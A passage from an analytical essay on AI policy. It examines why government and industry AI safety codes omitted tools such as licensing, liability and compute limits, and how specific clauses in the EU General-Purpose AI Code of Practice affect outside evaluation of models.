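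Competition is a poor explanation for the White House commitments of 2023, since the officials behind them were asking for new laws. It is also a poor explanation for China, which competes as hard as any country and has kept its approval system throughout. The Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market three months before it praised self-policing. Competition may make governments reluctant to adopt permanent rules that would bind them as well as the companies, but still willing to intervene when something frightens them.

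#### Doubts about feasibility

In the table, the codes come closer to omitting the easiest tools than the hardest, which is the opposite of what we would expect if officials left out whatever they thought would not work. No code has a compute limit, even though one is easy to state and, for very large training runs, fairly easy to check. Two of the codes include capability thresholds, although Anthropic found its own so ambiguous that it rewrote its policy.

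A better version of this explanation depends on who has to do the difficult part. Officials may include thresholds because companies will have to interpret them, and omit licensing because a government agency would have to judge the models itself. That fits the senators' 2023 framework, which never clearly defined a licensable model, and governments' failure to produce shared thresholds. It does not fit the omission of liability, which requires no official to predict anything, and courts already handle harder cases. The June 2026 reviews also count against it, because American officials dealt with three models in a few weeks, though nobody outside the government can tell how well they judged them.

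Doubts about feasibility can therefore justify caution about a particular draft, but they do not explain why the remaining tools were the ones companies control.

#### Divided supporters

Supporters of strong rules have often disagreed about which rules they want. The European consumer group BEUC criticised the liability directive for still requiring victims to prove fault. AI Now attacked the kind of compute threshold that others wanted to base licensing on. In September 2026, members of Congress were promoting a safety board, a way to shut systems down, a federal power to block models and a ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers have limited time, so these disagreements can help opponents by delaying action.

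This lack of unity may have mattered in Congress, although nobody seems to have measured its effect. It cannot have decided the California case, because SB 1047 passed both houses by wide margins before the governor vetoed it. Even with greater unity, Cruz could still have objected to Warner's bill. Strong tools can also be combined, as in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which includes both licensing and a right to sue.

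Of the five explanations, division among supporters has the least evidence. The others are hard to separate because they often operate together. With the accord, a company drafted the text, each signatory had a veto, and the president did not want a law. If only one of these had been different, the result might have been much the same, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the omissions each one caused.

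### What happened to a company that refused?

In the setter model's terms, the White House, G7 and Seoul texts had a weak default, because a company that declined to sign could carry on as before, apart from some bad publicity. Senators were discussing licences in 2023, but they were too far from passing a law to change what companies would sign. The EU had nearly finished its AI Act when companies met at Seoul, but the Act would apply to companies whether or not they signed, so it gave them no reason to accept more.

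The two liability cases differed in what law would apply if the new legislation failed. Without a bill, California would have no state law on frontier safety. In Europe, the revised product liability law had improved victims' position four months before the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive. That probably made the withdrawal easier, because the directive's supporters now had less to gain from it.

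Companies faced a strict default twice. The first was with the EU code, because the Act also binds companies that refuse to sign (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission said that signing brings less administrative work and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The second was in June 2026, when Anthropic accepted the Commerce Department's conditions to get its two models back on the market.

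The Anthropic case also shows the danger of a very harsh default, this time for a company. Officials could have asked for nearly anything, whether or not it made people safer.

Meta refused to sign the EU code, which is backed by a regulator, but its chief executive drafted the accord, which is not. This is what one would expect from a company that wants few outside constraints. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU code but did not sign the accord, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the lunch. They faced no penalty for not signing the accord, though that may have had nothing to do with their decisions.

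#### A government that wants less than industry

The basic model assumes that whoever accepts or rejects the proposal wants what the public wants, so it needs one change for the accord. Suppose the default is still 10, but the president's ideal is 12, while the public's is 50. The default is only two points from the president's ideal, so the president will accept proposals between 10 and 14.

Suppose also that Meta's ideal is 13 and Anthropic's is 40. If Meta writes the draft, it proposes 13 and gets it. If Anthropic writes the draft, it can get no more than 14, which is only one point higher. If the president shared the public's ideal of 50, Anthropic could propose 40 and get it, but only as a binding law, because Meta would not sign anything above 16.

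These numbers are invented, and different numbers would make the drafter matter more. But they illustrate how Zuckerberg's authorship, the most direct evidence of industry influence in any of the cases, may have changed the text very little, because a president unwilling to accept much would have rejected a stronger draft from anybody.

### When clauses matter more than the menu

Once legislators pass a statute, the policy options are largely fixed until they amend it, and people who want better rules can work only on the wording. That wording matters a great deal if somebody can enforce it, especially if it determines how often outsiders examine a model.

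The EU code's rule on outside evaluation is a good example. A company can skip the evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that comparison depends partly on whether the models perform similarly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If a company releases five models in a year with about the same benchmark scores, the same menu could lead to one outside evaluation or five, depending on how strictly the rule is read. A strict reading would require all five because similar scores on written tests can hide different abilities in a laboratory.

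Another clause could make the code stricter over time. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. If researchers find a better way to detect hidden abilities, the Commission could argue that a company should use it, though the company could cite the word "often" to disagree. The companies at Seoul made a similar promise, to "take into account emerging best practice" (AGORA), but a company that broke it would risk criticism and no fine under the Seoul text.

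Important changes can also look like editorial ones. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its focus as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the code, but it also removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every company had to assess.

Civil society groups were therefore right to fight over clauses in the spring of 2025, because the Act had already settled who would decide on releases and no exemption could change that. The same effort might have achieved more if campaigners had directed it at the statute in the autumn of 2023, when negotiators were still considering independent auditors for the most capable models.
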